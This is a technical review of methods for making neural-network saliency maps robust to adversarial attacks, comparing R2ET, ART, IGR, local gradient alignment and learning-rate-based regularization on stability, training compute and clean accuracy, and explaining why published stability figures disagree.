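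Shrinking all the logits by the same factor raises the classification loss from 0.007 to 0.19. But Chen and colleagues select their networks by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which this shrinking doesn't change. A network could therefore lower its R2ET loss this way and still be selected. Rescaling can't inflate the published stability scores, because top-k overlap doesn't depend on scale, but it does let training lower the R2ET loss without making the ranking more stable.

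Normalising the map removes this option. Chen and colleagues explain in the preprint that the MNIST scores are absolute gradients that add up to 1, while the tabular and CIFAR-10 scores are not normalised. If $S$ is the share of the total score that the top k features hold, the sum of the gaps in a normalised map is $dS - k$. On MNIST, the gap term thus rewards concentrating the score in the top features, provided that training uses the same normalised maps as the evaluation. This at least changes the map, but the gap term does not depend on how evenly the score is spread within the top k.

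### Results on eight datasets

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ROCT) and two sets of brain networks (ADHD and BP). The MNIST network compares pairs of images of the digits 3 and 8. ROCT consists of retinal scans, and its scores are the activations of 512 neurons near the network's output rather than pixel gradients. The attack minimises the sum of the gaps, which disturbs rankings more than an attack on the squared difference between maps. The table gives the top-k overlap after this attack. The paper gives $k=8$ for tabular data and $k=50$ for the rest in its main results, but lists $k=100$ for CIFAR-10 in the settings elsewhere.

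| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus | Hessian penalty | R2ET | R2ET-mm | Gap only | Gap only, mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 97.4% | 87.1% | 92.1% | 87.8% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 95.4% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 75.1% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.5% | 82.6% | 92.0% | 82.1% | 91.0% | 95.3% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 67.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
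| ROCT | 71.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% | 79.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 42.5% | 58.2% | 71.6% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| BP | 69.4% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 71.5% | 73.8% | 70.9% | 72.4% |

Full R2ET beats ordinary training on every dataset except Bank, but its advantage over the Hessian penalty is much less consistent. Stabilising rankings with little computation would be most useful on the three image datasets. There, R2ET is within half a point of the Hessian penalty on MNIST and ROCT and two points behind it on CIFAR-10, where R2ET-mm leads by 0.9 points. The Hessian penalty alone therefore provides most of R2ET's benefit on images.

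The gap term makes the clearest difference on tabular data. Without the Hessian term, it keeps all eight top features on Bank, compared with 83% for ordinary training and 78% for the Hessian penalty. But softplus alone does nearly as well on Adult and Bank, and does better on COMPAS, keeping 99.5% against 95.3% for the best version of R2ET. When only the top two features on COMPAS count, R2ET keeps 79%, while softplus and ordinary weight decay both keep 100%. The overlaps on tabular data are high partly because there are few features. COMPAS has 16, so two unrelated rankings would share half of their top eight on average.

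*Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) suggests that widening the gaps is enough when there are few features, and that the Hessian penalty hurts because it also narrows the gaps. Another possible explanation is the architecture. The tabular networks have one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, followed by a sigmoid. Between kinks, $\nabla m$ is constant, so the map changes only in scale and its ranking can't change. The exact Hessian there measures only this change in scale and misses the jumps at the kinks, where all the swaps happen. This fits the poor results of the exact Hessian penalty, which kept 77% on COMPAS against 84% for ordinary training, and the good results of softplus, which smooths the kinks.

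R2ET's largest lead over the Hessian penalty is 13 points on ADHD, but its network also predicts less well there, with an AUC of 0.717 compared with 0.762 for the Hessian penalty and 0.766 for ordinary training. R2ET-mm has an AUC of 0.759 on ADHD, but its overlap is only 0.6 points above the Hessian penalty's. On BP, the Hessian penalty has the highest overlap but a lower AUC than R2ET-mm (0.658 against 0.689), so Chen and colleagues put its result in brackets. They do not bracket R2ET's result on ADHD. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* points out that a network's maps can be most stable once its accuracy has fallen to chance, so it is hard to credit the loss for stability that comes with worse predictions.

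The comparison also favours R2ET because it has four versions. The best of them beats the Hessian penalty on seven datasets, but which version is best varies by dataset, and the preprint adds a choice between plain and exponential gaps. Chen and colleagues recommend the gap-only versions for data with few features and the full versions for data with many. They derived this rule from the same results, so it needs testing on new datasets. Their significance tests compare the best version of R2ET with the best other method, excluding the bracketed result on BP. R2ET is significantly better on Bank, CIFAR-10, ADHD and BP, and significantly worse on COMPAS. The differences on the other three datasets are not significant.

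The stability carries over to IG maps on most datasets, although R2ET trains on plain gradients. On MNIST, 90% of the top features in IG maps survive the attack, compared with 83% after ordinary training. On Adult, however, ordinary training keeps 72%, while the four versions of R2ET keep between 54% and 57%.

### Thickness and attack effort

To support thickness as a measure of stability, Chen and colleagues counted the attack steps it took for a top feature to first swap rank with a feature outside the top group. For the R2ET network on COMPAS, this count had a correlation of 0.89 with an input's thickness and 0.06 with the Hessian norm.

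The thickness in this comparison can't be the average gap that R2ET's theory uses, because the reported values are close to 1 even for the ordinary Adult network, whose scores are all below about 0.15. The values fit the older definition, which is the share of the line on which a pair keeps its order. Chen and colleagues also measured thickness with inputs from the attack itself. If the first swap comes after 900 of 1,000 steps, the pairs have kept their order for most of the way, so the thickness has to be high. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how thickness was measured.

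Measuring thickness at random inputs is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the attack's path. For the same network on COMPAS, the correlation drops to 0.31 for the average thickness over a few random inputs and to 0.58 for the lowest. The correlations are weaker on larger inputs, where steps are counted until the overlap falls below 80%.

| R2ET network | Thickness, attacked inputs | Thickness, random inputs (mean) | Hessian norm |
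|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| ADHD | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| BP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Thickness at random inputs still predicts attack effort better than the Hessian norm on four of the five datasets. The Hessian correlations also have the wrong sign, since a larger Hessian should make swaps happen sooner. Gaps and curvature may grow together from input to input, as they do when a map is rescaled. The Hessian norm alone would then be a poor guide to the ranking.

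A theorem in the same paper gives an upper limit on the number of steps that one attack algorithm needs before it stops. The limit grows with the range of possible gaps, and Chen and colleagues infer that wider gaps make attacks harder. An upper limit doesn't support this inference, because an attack can finish long before reaching it. They would need a lower limit to show that wide gaps delay the attacker.

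### Ranking losses from 2026

The more recent *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* also uses a ranking loss, for a related problem. It divides an image into regions and uses a greedy search to pick them in order of importance. It then trains the classifier so that the search picks the corresponding regions, in the same order, after a geometric transformation such as a flip. At each step, the loss requires only that the chosen region outscore the others by a margin, not that all the regions keep a strict order. A margin loss usually has the form $\max(0, m - h)$, where $m$ is the margin and $h$ is the gap, so it stops rewarding a wider gap once $h$ reaches $m$, while R2ET's gap term has no such limit.

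*Learn to Rank* (2026) makes sorting differentiable with a Sinkhorn method that assigns each score to several ranks at once, with most of the weight on the nearest, so the result changes smoothly with the scores. It also works on regions, partly to reduce computation (a 14 × 14 grid has only 19,110 pairs) and partly because a model that scores single pixels could exploit high-frequency artefacts in the classifier. But this method trains a separate model to produce the maps and doesn't change the classifier, so the classifier's own gradient map stays just as easy to attack.

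Both approaches suggest changes to R2ET. Applying a margin to normalised scores would remove the reward for rescaling, and grouping pixels into regions would reduce the number of nearly tied scores. Neither change guarantees stability under attack, so both would need to be tested against the ranking attack and compared with a well-tuned Hessian penalty.

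## Training time and clean accuracy compared with min-max training

The R2ET and local gradient alignment papers present their methods as needing less computation than min-max training because they avoid the search for a damaging input. Each update still takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one because the loss contains input gradients. How the total compares with min-max training depends on how many steps the search takes and how many input gradients each step needs.

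### Gradient passes per update

A pass here is one run of backpropagation through the network for a batch, with respect to either the pixels or the weights. Forward passes are not counted. An input gradient inside a loss therefore takes two passes, one to compute it and one to differentiate it.

Ordinary training takes one pass per update. Ten-step adversarial training takes 11, ten to move the pixels and one to update the weights.

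Singh and colleagues' ART searches for only three steps, but each step takes four passes because it computes and differentiates the input gradients of two classes. The weight update takes another four passes for the triplet loss and one for the classification loss, for a total of 17. ART's search has fewer steps than that of ten-step adversarial training but takes more computation.

IG-NORM requires far more passes. With its MNIST settings of 40 steps and a 10-point approximation of IG, the search alone takes 40 × 10 × 2 = 800 passes. If the weight update also uses 10 points, the total is 821.

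IGR reuses the perturbed image from adversarial training and compares two IG maps. With 10 points per map, the comparison takes 20 input gradients and 20 more passes to differentiate them, so IGR with ten-step adversarial training takes 51 passes per update. A second ten-step search, for the image that most changes the map's direction, would add 200 passes. Reusing the image avoids about four fifths of the total computation, but each update still takes almost five times as many passes as adversarial training alone. Wang and Kong describe the computation as similar to that of earlier methods. They don't state how many IG points or attack steps they used, and with 50 points per map the total would be 211 passes.

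Local gradient alignment computes two input gradients, one at the clean image and one at a random neighbour. It treats the first as a constant and differentiates the second. With the classification loss, that makes four passes. R2ET computes two input gradients and differentiates both, for a total of five. Chen and colleagues count only two extra passes for R2ET because they include computing these gradients but not differentiating them.

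Differentiating an input gradient takes longer than an ordinary pass because the software must go back through both the forward and the backward computation. The last column of the table therefore counts each of these passes as two.

| Training | Perturbed input | Passes per update | With second-order passes counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 1 | 1 |
| R2ET, gaps only | None | 3 | 4 |
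| Local gradient alignment | One random point | 4 | 5 |
| R2ET | One fixed small step | 5 | 7 |
| AT, 10 steps | Search | 11 | 11 |
| ART, 3 steps | Search | 17 | 25 |
| IGR with 10-step AT, 10-point IG | Borrowed from AT | 51 | 71 |
| IG-NORM, 40 steps, 10-point IG | Search | 821 | 1,231 |

### Measured times and memory

Neither Singh and colleagues nor Wang and Kong report training times, but the few timings in other papers roughly fit these counts. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* found that penalizing the length of the input gradient made training about four times slower, and the two ways of counting give factors of three and four. They give the same factors for GradAlign, which made single-step adversarial training take about three times as long. Treating the clean gradient as a constant in local gradient alignment should save 20% or 29% of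 the time by these counts, and Joo and colleagues reported that it made training about 25% faster.

Memory figures are even scarcer. *Implicit Regularization* (title shortened) calls the memory overhead of explicit curvature penalties and adversarial training prohibitive at scale but gives no measurements. Differentiating an input gradient requires storing intermediate results from both the forward and backward computations. A simple implementation of IGR with 10-point maps stores these results for 20 gradients at once for every image in the batch. A program can avoid this by computing both maps without storing intermediate results, differentiating the cosine with respect to each map, and then recomputing the gradients one path point at a time. This takes 20 more passes, raising the total from 51 to 71. Local gradient alignment has to store results for only one gradient, and R2ET for two.

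Two years before Joo and colleagues experimented on ImageNet-100, Ivankay and colleagues had trained with a seven-step search on a subset of ImageNet. Singh and colleagues had also already used ART to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on CUB-200, a set of 11,788 bird photographs. The search makes such experiments slow but still feasible. Joo and colleagues nonetheless describe their experiments as the first test of robust saliency maps beyond CIFAR-10, which they credit to the efficiency of their loss.

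Training time depends on the number of updates as well as the computation each one takes. Singh and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with ART for 100 epochs, which at 17 passes per update takes as much computation as 1,700 epochs of ordinary training. R2ET retrains an existing network for at most ten epochs, equivalent to 50 ordinary ones. Most of that difference comes from starting with a trained network, which min-max methods can also do, as Ivankay and colleagues' method did.

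### Adversarial training with a shorter search

Adversarial training with $n$ search steps takes $n + 1$ passes. If all passes take the same time, a three-step version takes as long as local gradient alignment, and a four-step version takes as long as R2ET. Single-step adversarial training takes two passes, but it can collapse without a safeguard such as GradAlign. The losses without a search are therefore faster to train with than min-max training only if stable maps require a search of more than a few steps.

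Chen and colleagues compare R2ET's compute requirements with those of adversarial training that uses 40 search iterations. But their stability experiments use a fast variant of adversarial training, which they chose to match R2ET's compute budget. R2ET had more stable top features than this variant on most of the eight datasets. This is good evidence that R2ET makes better use of limited compute, but it doesn't show that R2ET is as stable as the 40-step training it is supposed to replace.

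Joo and colleagues compared local gradient alignment with ART on LeNet. Local gradient alignment gave more stable saliency maps under random noise (0.895 against 0.837), with nearly the same clean accuracy (86.1% against 86.3%). Based on the pass count, it needs about a quarter of ART's computation per update.

The ART network in this comparison lost only half a point of accuracy compared with the unpenalised network, whereas Singh and colleagues' wide residual network lost more than five points with ART. Joo and colleagues may have had to use ART at a mild setting to keep accuracy high. The test also used random noise, so the result does not show how stable the maps are under attack.

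Wang and Kong compared training methods under attack, including the min-max methods and Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues' eigenvalue penalty, which limits the curvature of the classification loss without a search. The table gives Kendall's correlation between IG maps before and after the attack. For each dataset, all methods used the same architecture.

| Training | Target of the search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
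|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No search | 0.0955 | 0.1884 | 0.1662 |
| Eigenvalue penalty | No search | 0.1650 | 0.4321 | 0.5498 |
| AT | Prediction | 0.1846 | 0.1516 | 0.5578 |
| TRADES | Prediction | 0.2127 | 0.2582 | 0.6903 |
| ART | Match between gradient and image | 0.1439 | 0.2079 | 0.6875 |
| IG-NORM | Map | 0.1562 | 0.3446 | 0.5811 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | Prediction and map | 0.2240 | 0.4097 | 0.6901 |
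| AdvAAT | Prediction and map | 0.3791 | 0.5810 | 0.5484 |

The eigenvalue penalty does about as well as adversarial training on CIFAR-10, slightly worse on MNIST and much better on Fashion-MNIST. It also beats IG-NORM on two of the three datasets, even though IG-NORM's search takes far more computation. So a large improvement under attack doesn't require a search during training. But on every dataset the best min-max method beats the penalty by 0.14 to 0.21, and no single method is best on all three.

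Wang and Kong don't report the clean accuracy of the networks trained with the eigenvalue penalty, ART, IG-NORM, IG-SUM-NORM or AdvAAT, so some of the differences in stability could reflect how much accuracy each network lost. Their comparison also omits local gradient alignment and R2ET, the two methods for which a test like this would be most useful.

### Raising the learning rate

*Implicit Regularization* proposes implicit curvature regularization, which takes even less compute. It adds nothing to the loss and trains with a learning rate close to the highest that doesn't make training diverge. Each update still takes one pass.

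Suppose that near a minimum the loss is $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $w$ is a weight's distance from the minimum and $a$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta a)w$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance grows with every step, so training can't settle there. Training can settle in minima with curvature up to 400 at a learning rate of 0.005, but only up to 4 at a learning rate of 0.5.

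Saliency maps depend on curvature with respect to the input, so the argument needs a link between the two. The first layer of a network multiplies its weights $W$ by the input $x$. If $r$ is the gradient of an output with respect to that layer's result, the gradient with respect to the weights has length $\|r\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the input is at most $\|W\|\,\|r\|$ long. Small weight gradients therefore imply small input gradients, provided that $\|x\|/\|W\|$ isn't too small. The full inequality adds a similar term for every layer and collects them in a factor $c$. Combining it with the stability limit gives

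$$\lambda_x \;\lesssim\; \frac{2}{c\,\eta},$$

where $\lambda_x$ is an approximation to the largest curvature with respect to the input.

Proposition 1 in the paper is that, as a result, a higher learning rate lowers input curvature on average, assuming that $c$ doesn't decrease. But a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower value. If $c = 1$, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 400 to 4, but the actual curvature could still rise from 1 to 4. The proof also assumes that the gap between the limit and the actual value shrinks as the learning rate rises. This example satisfies that assumption, which makes the proposition harder to prove, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

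The main experiments use Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 image transformer. The ResNet-50's learning rate was 0.5 for implicit regularization and 0.005 for all other methods. The transformer became unstable at a uniformly high rate, so its last layer trained at 0.01 and the rest at 0.1. In the table, "map change" is the distance between the gradient maps before and after an attack, both scaled to length 1. Lower values are better.

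| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 map change | Transformer accuracy | Transformer map change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| AT, single step | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Implicit, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

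Raising the learning rate reduces the ResNet-50's map change from 0.61 (an angle of about 36 degrees) to 0.10 (about 6 degrees). This matches the explicit penalty's result in about a quarter of the training time, but accuracy is one point lower. The transformer's maps were already fairly stable, so they had less room to improve.

The explicit penalty in this comparison is the squared length of the input gradient, not a Hessian penalty like R2ET's or an alignment loss, so the result doesn't show that a high learning rate can replace either. The explicit penalty also works less well with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it increased the map change from 0.35 to 0.57. The high learning rate reduced the change to 0.24, adversarial training to 0.18 and softplus to 0.08. Softplus also adds no passes, but on Imagenette its ResNet-50 was eight points less accurate than the one with a high learning rate.

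Adversarial training in these experiments is much weaker than the usual version. On Imagenette it takes a single search step, with a perturbation limit of 0.0001 for the ResNet-50 and 0.001 for the transformer, on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The objective as written in the paper adds the loss at the perturbed image to the loss at the clean one. When the two images are almost identical, this nearly doubles the ordinary loss, which for stochastic gradient descent is the same as doubling the learning rate. Part of the apparent benefit of adversarial training may therefore be another effect of the learning rate.

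The low learning rate in the other rows is also a problem. It was chosen so that every method would train without diverging, and then only each method's own settings were tuned. Ordinary training gained six points of accuracy when the learning rate rose, which suggests that the lower rate was a poor choice even if only accuracy matters. The experiments show that the learning rate can affect stability as much as an added loss does, but they don't show which method would do best if each had its best learning rate.

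### Clean accuracy

The next table lists clean accuracies for the losses in this report. The min-max column shows results for adversarial training, except where the row names TRADES or MART. A dash means the comparison has no network of that column's type.

| Loss | Dataset and network | Ordinary | Min-max | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | CIFAR-10, wide residual | 95.3% | 87.3% | 89.8% |
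| | SVHN, wide residual | 95.7% | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| | GTSRB, wide residual | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| | Flower, wide residual | 93.9% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 70.3% | 77.5% |
| ART variant: change in gradient | CIFAR-10, wide residual | 95.3% | 87.3% | 91.3% |
| ART variant: Euclidean distance to image | CIFAR-10, wide residual | 95.3% | 87.3% | 91.7% |
| ART variant: cosine distance to image | CIFAR-10, wide residual | 95.3% | 87.3% | 89.2% |
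| ART variant: least likely class as negative | CIFAR-10, wide residual | 95.3% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Local gradient alignment | CIFAR-10, LeNet | 86.8% | – | 86.1% |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0% | – | 93.0% |
| | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 79.0% | – | 78.0% |
| IGR with AT | Fashion-MNIST | – | 89.8% | 81.0% |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | – | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| IGR with TRADES | Fashion-MNIST | – | 78.8% | 80.6% |
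| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | – | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| IGR with MART | Fashion-MNIST | – | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | – | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| R2ET | ADHD brain networks (AUC) | 0.766 | – | 0.717 |

ART is more accurate than adversarial training on all five datasets. The difference is largest on CUB-200, at seven points, and smallest on GTSRB. On Flower, the difference is less than one of the 136 test images. With a VGG network instead, ART was also more accurate than ordinary training on CUB-200, at 74.5% compared with 72.9%.

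The adversarially trained networks, however, classify more attacked images correctly than ART's on the first four datasets. On Flower they classify 70% correctly, compared with 33% for ART. Training with smaller perturbations usually preserves more clean accuracy, so adversarial training could probably match ART's clean accuracy with a smaller $\epsilon$. Comparing the methods at equal clean accuracy would show how much of ART's advantage comes from the alignment loss. Combining the two methods in one search gave Singh and colleagues their highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but it lowered clean accuracy to 85.3%, less than either method alone.

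The two ART variants that use a Euclidean distance lose about four points of accuracy relative to ordinary training. Those that use a cosine distance, including ART itself, lose five or six points but have far more stable maps. Among these losses, greater stability came with lower accuracy, though the two groups differ by only about two points.

ART also loses accuracy in ways that clean test images don't show. Singh and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of corrupted image, such as blurred or noisy ones. ART was more accurate than ordinary training on 12 of them, and it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 49% to 85%. But it lowered accuracy from 92% to 71% in fog and from 88% to 57% when the contrast changed. Adversarial training has almost the same weakness, so these losses seem to come from robust training in general rather than from using the image as a target.

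IGR's figures compare it with min-max methods, not ordinary training. Clean accuracy improved in seven of nine comparisons, including two on MNIST, where all scores were above 99%. It stayed the same for TRADES on MNIST. IGR lowered accuracy only for adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, from 89.75% to 80.98%. This is also the only case in which IGR greatly improved the stability of plain adversarial training. Wang and Kong report no loss of accuracy on natural images, which overlooks this drop of almost nine points. The two TRADES networks give better support for IGR on Fashion-MNIST, since both stability and accuracy rose.

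Local gradient alignment loses little accuracy partly because Joo and colleagues limited the loss to one point. Both ResNet-18 networks lost exactly one point, so the limit probably determined how strong the penalty could be. The figures show how much stability the method can gain with a one-point loss of accuracy. These losses can't be compared directly with ART's loss of 5.4 points, because Singh and colleagues set no such limit.

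When Chen and colleagues selected R2ET's settings, they also limited how much predictive performance it could lose. They report AUC, which can stay the same while accuracy changes. The AUC loss on the ADHD data is still noticeable, at 0.049.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Adversarially trained models reach a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 87.3% in Singh and colleagues' experiments, 80.3% in Ivankay and colleagues' and 73.1% in Wang and Kong's. This 14-point range is wider than most differences between methods within a single paper, so a fair comparison has to train every method on the same architecture and tune the learning rate separately for each.

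A fair comparison has to fix the total computation, including the runs spent on tuning. If all passes count equally, 100 epochs of ten-step adversarial training take as much computation as 275 epochs of local gradient alignment, 220 of R2ET or 65 of ART. Giving every method 100 epochs would favour those that use more computation per epoch. The comparison should include adversarial training with one to four search steps, because it takes about as much computation as the losses without a search.

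Accuracy is harder to set in advance, since each loss has its own weight. The simplest solution is to train several networks per method, with different weights or perturbation limits, and plot stability against clean accuracy. One method is then better than another if its maps are more stable at the same accuracy. A cap such as Joo and colleagues' selects one point on this curve, which is acceptable if the cap applies to every method, including min-max training.

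Finally, the comparison should use the same attack on every network's saliency maps, with the same perturbation limit and enough steps that adding more would do no further damage. Tests with random noise can supplement this attack but can't replace it.

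## Why published stability figures disagree

Singh and colleagues report a Kendall's correlation of 0.92 between ART's IG maps on CIFAR-10 before and after an attack. Wang and Kong trained ART themselves, attacked it on the same dataset with the same perturbation limit, and measured 0.69. On MNIST they measured 0.14. Gaps this large make it risky to compare two losses using figures from different papers.

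### Two tests of ART on CIFAR-10

| | Singh and colleagues | Wang and Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18 |
| Limit per pixel | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Attack steps | 50 | 200 |
| k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Difference the attack maximises | Kendall's correlation | Top-k overlap |
| Kendall's, ordinary training | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Kendall's, AT | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Kendall's, ART | 0.92 | 0.69 |
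| Top-k overlap, ordinary training | 40% | 47% |
| Top-k overlap, AT | 69% | 72% |
| Top-k overlap, ART | 93% | 70% |

Kendall's correlation is lower in Wang and Kong's test for all three networks. The largest drop, 0.33, is for ordinary training. Ordinary training has no special loss that they could have reimplemented incorrectly, so the drop must come from differences in the network, the training settings or the attack. The same differences could explain ART's drop of 0.23, even if Wang and Kong reimplemented ART correctly.

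The longer attack is one plausible cause. Singh and colleagues' 50 steps of 1/255 are enough to cross the allowed range several times, but 200 steps give the attacker more chances to find a damaging combination of pixels. The architecture is another plausible cause. Singh and colleagues used the IG-NORM paper's attack settings with a wide residual network, and ordinary training scored 0.56 instead of 0.50 on Flower and 0.76 instead of 0.68 on GTSRB. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, the architecture explains some of the 0.33 drop but not most of it.

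Kendall's correlation has no usable gradient, so it can't guide the steps of Singh and colleagues' attack. They call the attack a top-k variant, which suggests that the steps lower the highest saliency scores and that Kendall's correlation is used only to pick the most damaging of the resulting images. This selection would probably make their Kendall scores lower than Wang and Kong's, not higher. Neither paper states which softplus $\beta$ its attack used, although this choice can change how robust a map appears.

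The overlap figures are harder to reconcile. ART leads adversarial training by 24 points in its own paper and trails it by two in Wang and Kong's. Wang and Kong must have ranked the 3,072 colour values of each CIFAR-10 image separately, because any two sets of 1,000 drawn from its 1,024 pixels share at least 976. The average overlap expected by chance is then 33%, compared with 10% for pixels or 3% for colour values when $k = 100$. A higher chance level can explain why ordinary and adversarial training have slightly higher overlaps in Wang and Kong's test despite their lower Kendall's correlations, but not why ART's overlap falls by 22 points.

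ART may protect the top 100 scores much better than the next 900, or Wang and Kong's version may be weaker than the original. Their formula for ART evaluates the alignment loss at the clean image, whereas Singh and colleagues evaluate it at the perturbed image that the search finds. The printed formula may be a misprint, but if Wang and Kong trained with it, the search affected only the classification loss. Running both attacks on both networks would separate the effects of attack and training, and Singh and colleagues have published their code.

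The MNIST figure of 0.14 doesn't contradict the original paper, which has no MNIST results. Ivankay and colleagues had also found that ART's top-k overlap on MNIST was no better than adversarial training's. Wang and Kong's attack on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, and all their MNIST scores are low.

Ties lower these scores too. With a black baseline, every black pixel has an IG score of exactly zero. If 80% of the pixels are black, 64% of all pairs are tied, and the formula that Wang and Kong print counts each tie as zero. Even a map compared with itself would score only 0.36. Their best MNIST network scores 0.45, so their software probably uses the common version of Kendall's correlation that corrects for ties. With that version, the maximum is still 0.6 if the attack gives every black pixel a different non-zero score. ART's 0.14 is therefore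 best compared with the 0.18 of adversarial training in the same test, not with its 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

### What the attack tries to change

Chen and colleagues, who developed R2ET, compared two attacks. Their ranking attack lowers the sum of the gaps, while the squared-error attack maximises the squared distance between the two maps. The table shows the top-k overlap that remained in ordinary networks after each attack.

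| Dataset | Ranking attack | Squared-error attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 94.0% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| ROCT | 71.9% | 77.7% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 81.1% |
| BP | 69.4% | 88.9% |

On ADHD, the squared-error attack displaces about nine of the top 50 features, while the ranking attack displaces about 27. Someone who ran only the squared-error attack would consider the undefended network fairly stable.

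The squared-error attack can produce a large squared error without changing the ranking. Suppose the highest score in a map is 0.5 and the features on either side of the top-$k$ cutoff score 0.21 and 0.20. Raising the highest score to 0.9 adds 0.16 to the squared error but leaves the ranking unchanged. Swapping the scores of the two features at the cutoff adds only 0.0002, but it removes a feature from the top $k$.

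The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between training methods. On Adult, the network that Chen and colleagues call adversarially trained keeps 68.4% of its top features under the ranking attack, 19 points less than the ordinary network. Under the squared-error attack it keeps 91.4%, almost four points more. (The label is potentially confusing, because this training searches for the input that most disturbs the ranking and then minimises only the classification loss there. Wang and Kong's adversarial training searches for the input that most damages the prediction.)

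On ROCT, a dataset of retinal scans, R2ET scores higher than ordinary training under the ranking attack (79.3% against 71.9%) but lower under the squared-error attack (70.9% against 77.7%). The Hessian penalty scores at least 78% under both. Chen and colleagues write that the two attacks lead to similar conclusions, which isn't true on this dataset. R2ET's training loss contains the same sum of gaps that the ranking attack lowers, so that attack tests the property R2ET was trained to have.

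The ranking attack also has a weakness, because it can lower the sum by narrowing wide gaps or shrinking the whole map, without making any two features swap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can get stuck at a point where no pair has changed order. Running several attacks on each image and keeping the lowest overlap would be safer.

### Random noise

Joo and colleagues mainly test stability with random noise, which measures how much a map changes at typical points near an image, whereas an attack searches for the point where it changes most. If one perturbation in a thousand reverses a map and the others leave it unchanged, the average cosine similarity is 0.998, but an attacker who finds that perturbation gets −1. Joo and colleagues used ten noisy copies per image, which would miss that perturbation for 99% of images.

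A good score under noise is therefore weak evidence of stability under attack, although a bad score is strong evidence of instability because an attacker could use the same noise. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues randomly raised or lowered the value of every pixel in ImageNet photographs. They then measured the top-k overlap of three kinds of map, including DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparing the network's activations with those for a baseline image.

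| Map, ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | AT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38% | 17% |
| IG | 26% | 19% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% |

Adversarial training made gradient and IG maps less stable here, although it usually stabilises maps on small datasets. Kamath and colleagues conclude that its advantage disappears on larger ones. The DeepLIFT result is an exception, and tests with random changes don't measure how the two networks would compare under attack. But most of the evidence for min-max training comes from small images, and these results are a reason not to assume that its benefits carry over to ImageNet.

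### The picture-frame attack

Joo and colleagues' other test is an attack meant to make the saliency map look like a picture frame. They chose this shape because it hardly overlaps with the object in the photograph. The attack takes 100 steps and can change each pixel by up to 4/255 for LeNet and 2/255 for ResNet-18.

These limits are a half and a quarter of the usual 8/255. To first order, the change in the gradient is proportional to the size of the perturbation, so the ResNet-18 attack has about a quarter of the usual effect. The target also makes the attacker's task harder, because a perturbation can scramble the ranking without producing anything like a frame, and this attack would not search for such a perturbation.

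Joo and colleagues score the attack by insertion. They start from an all-zero image, restore the original pixels 5% at a time in the order given by the map, and average the probability of the true class. They do this for both the clean and the attacked map. The following scores are for gradient maps from LeNet on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty | Clean map | Attacked map | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.1 | 6.4 |
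| ART | 37.9 | 34.0 | 3.9 |
| Hessian | 37.6 | 31.7 | 5.9 |
| Euclidean | 41.1 | 33.4 | 7.7 |
| Euclidean + cosine | 43.3 | 35.8 | 7.5 |

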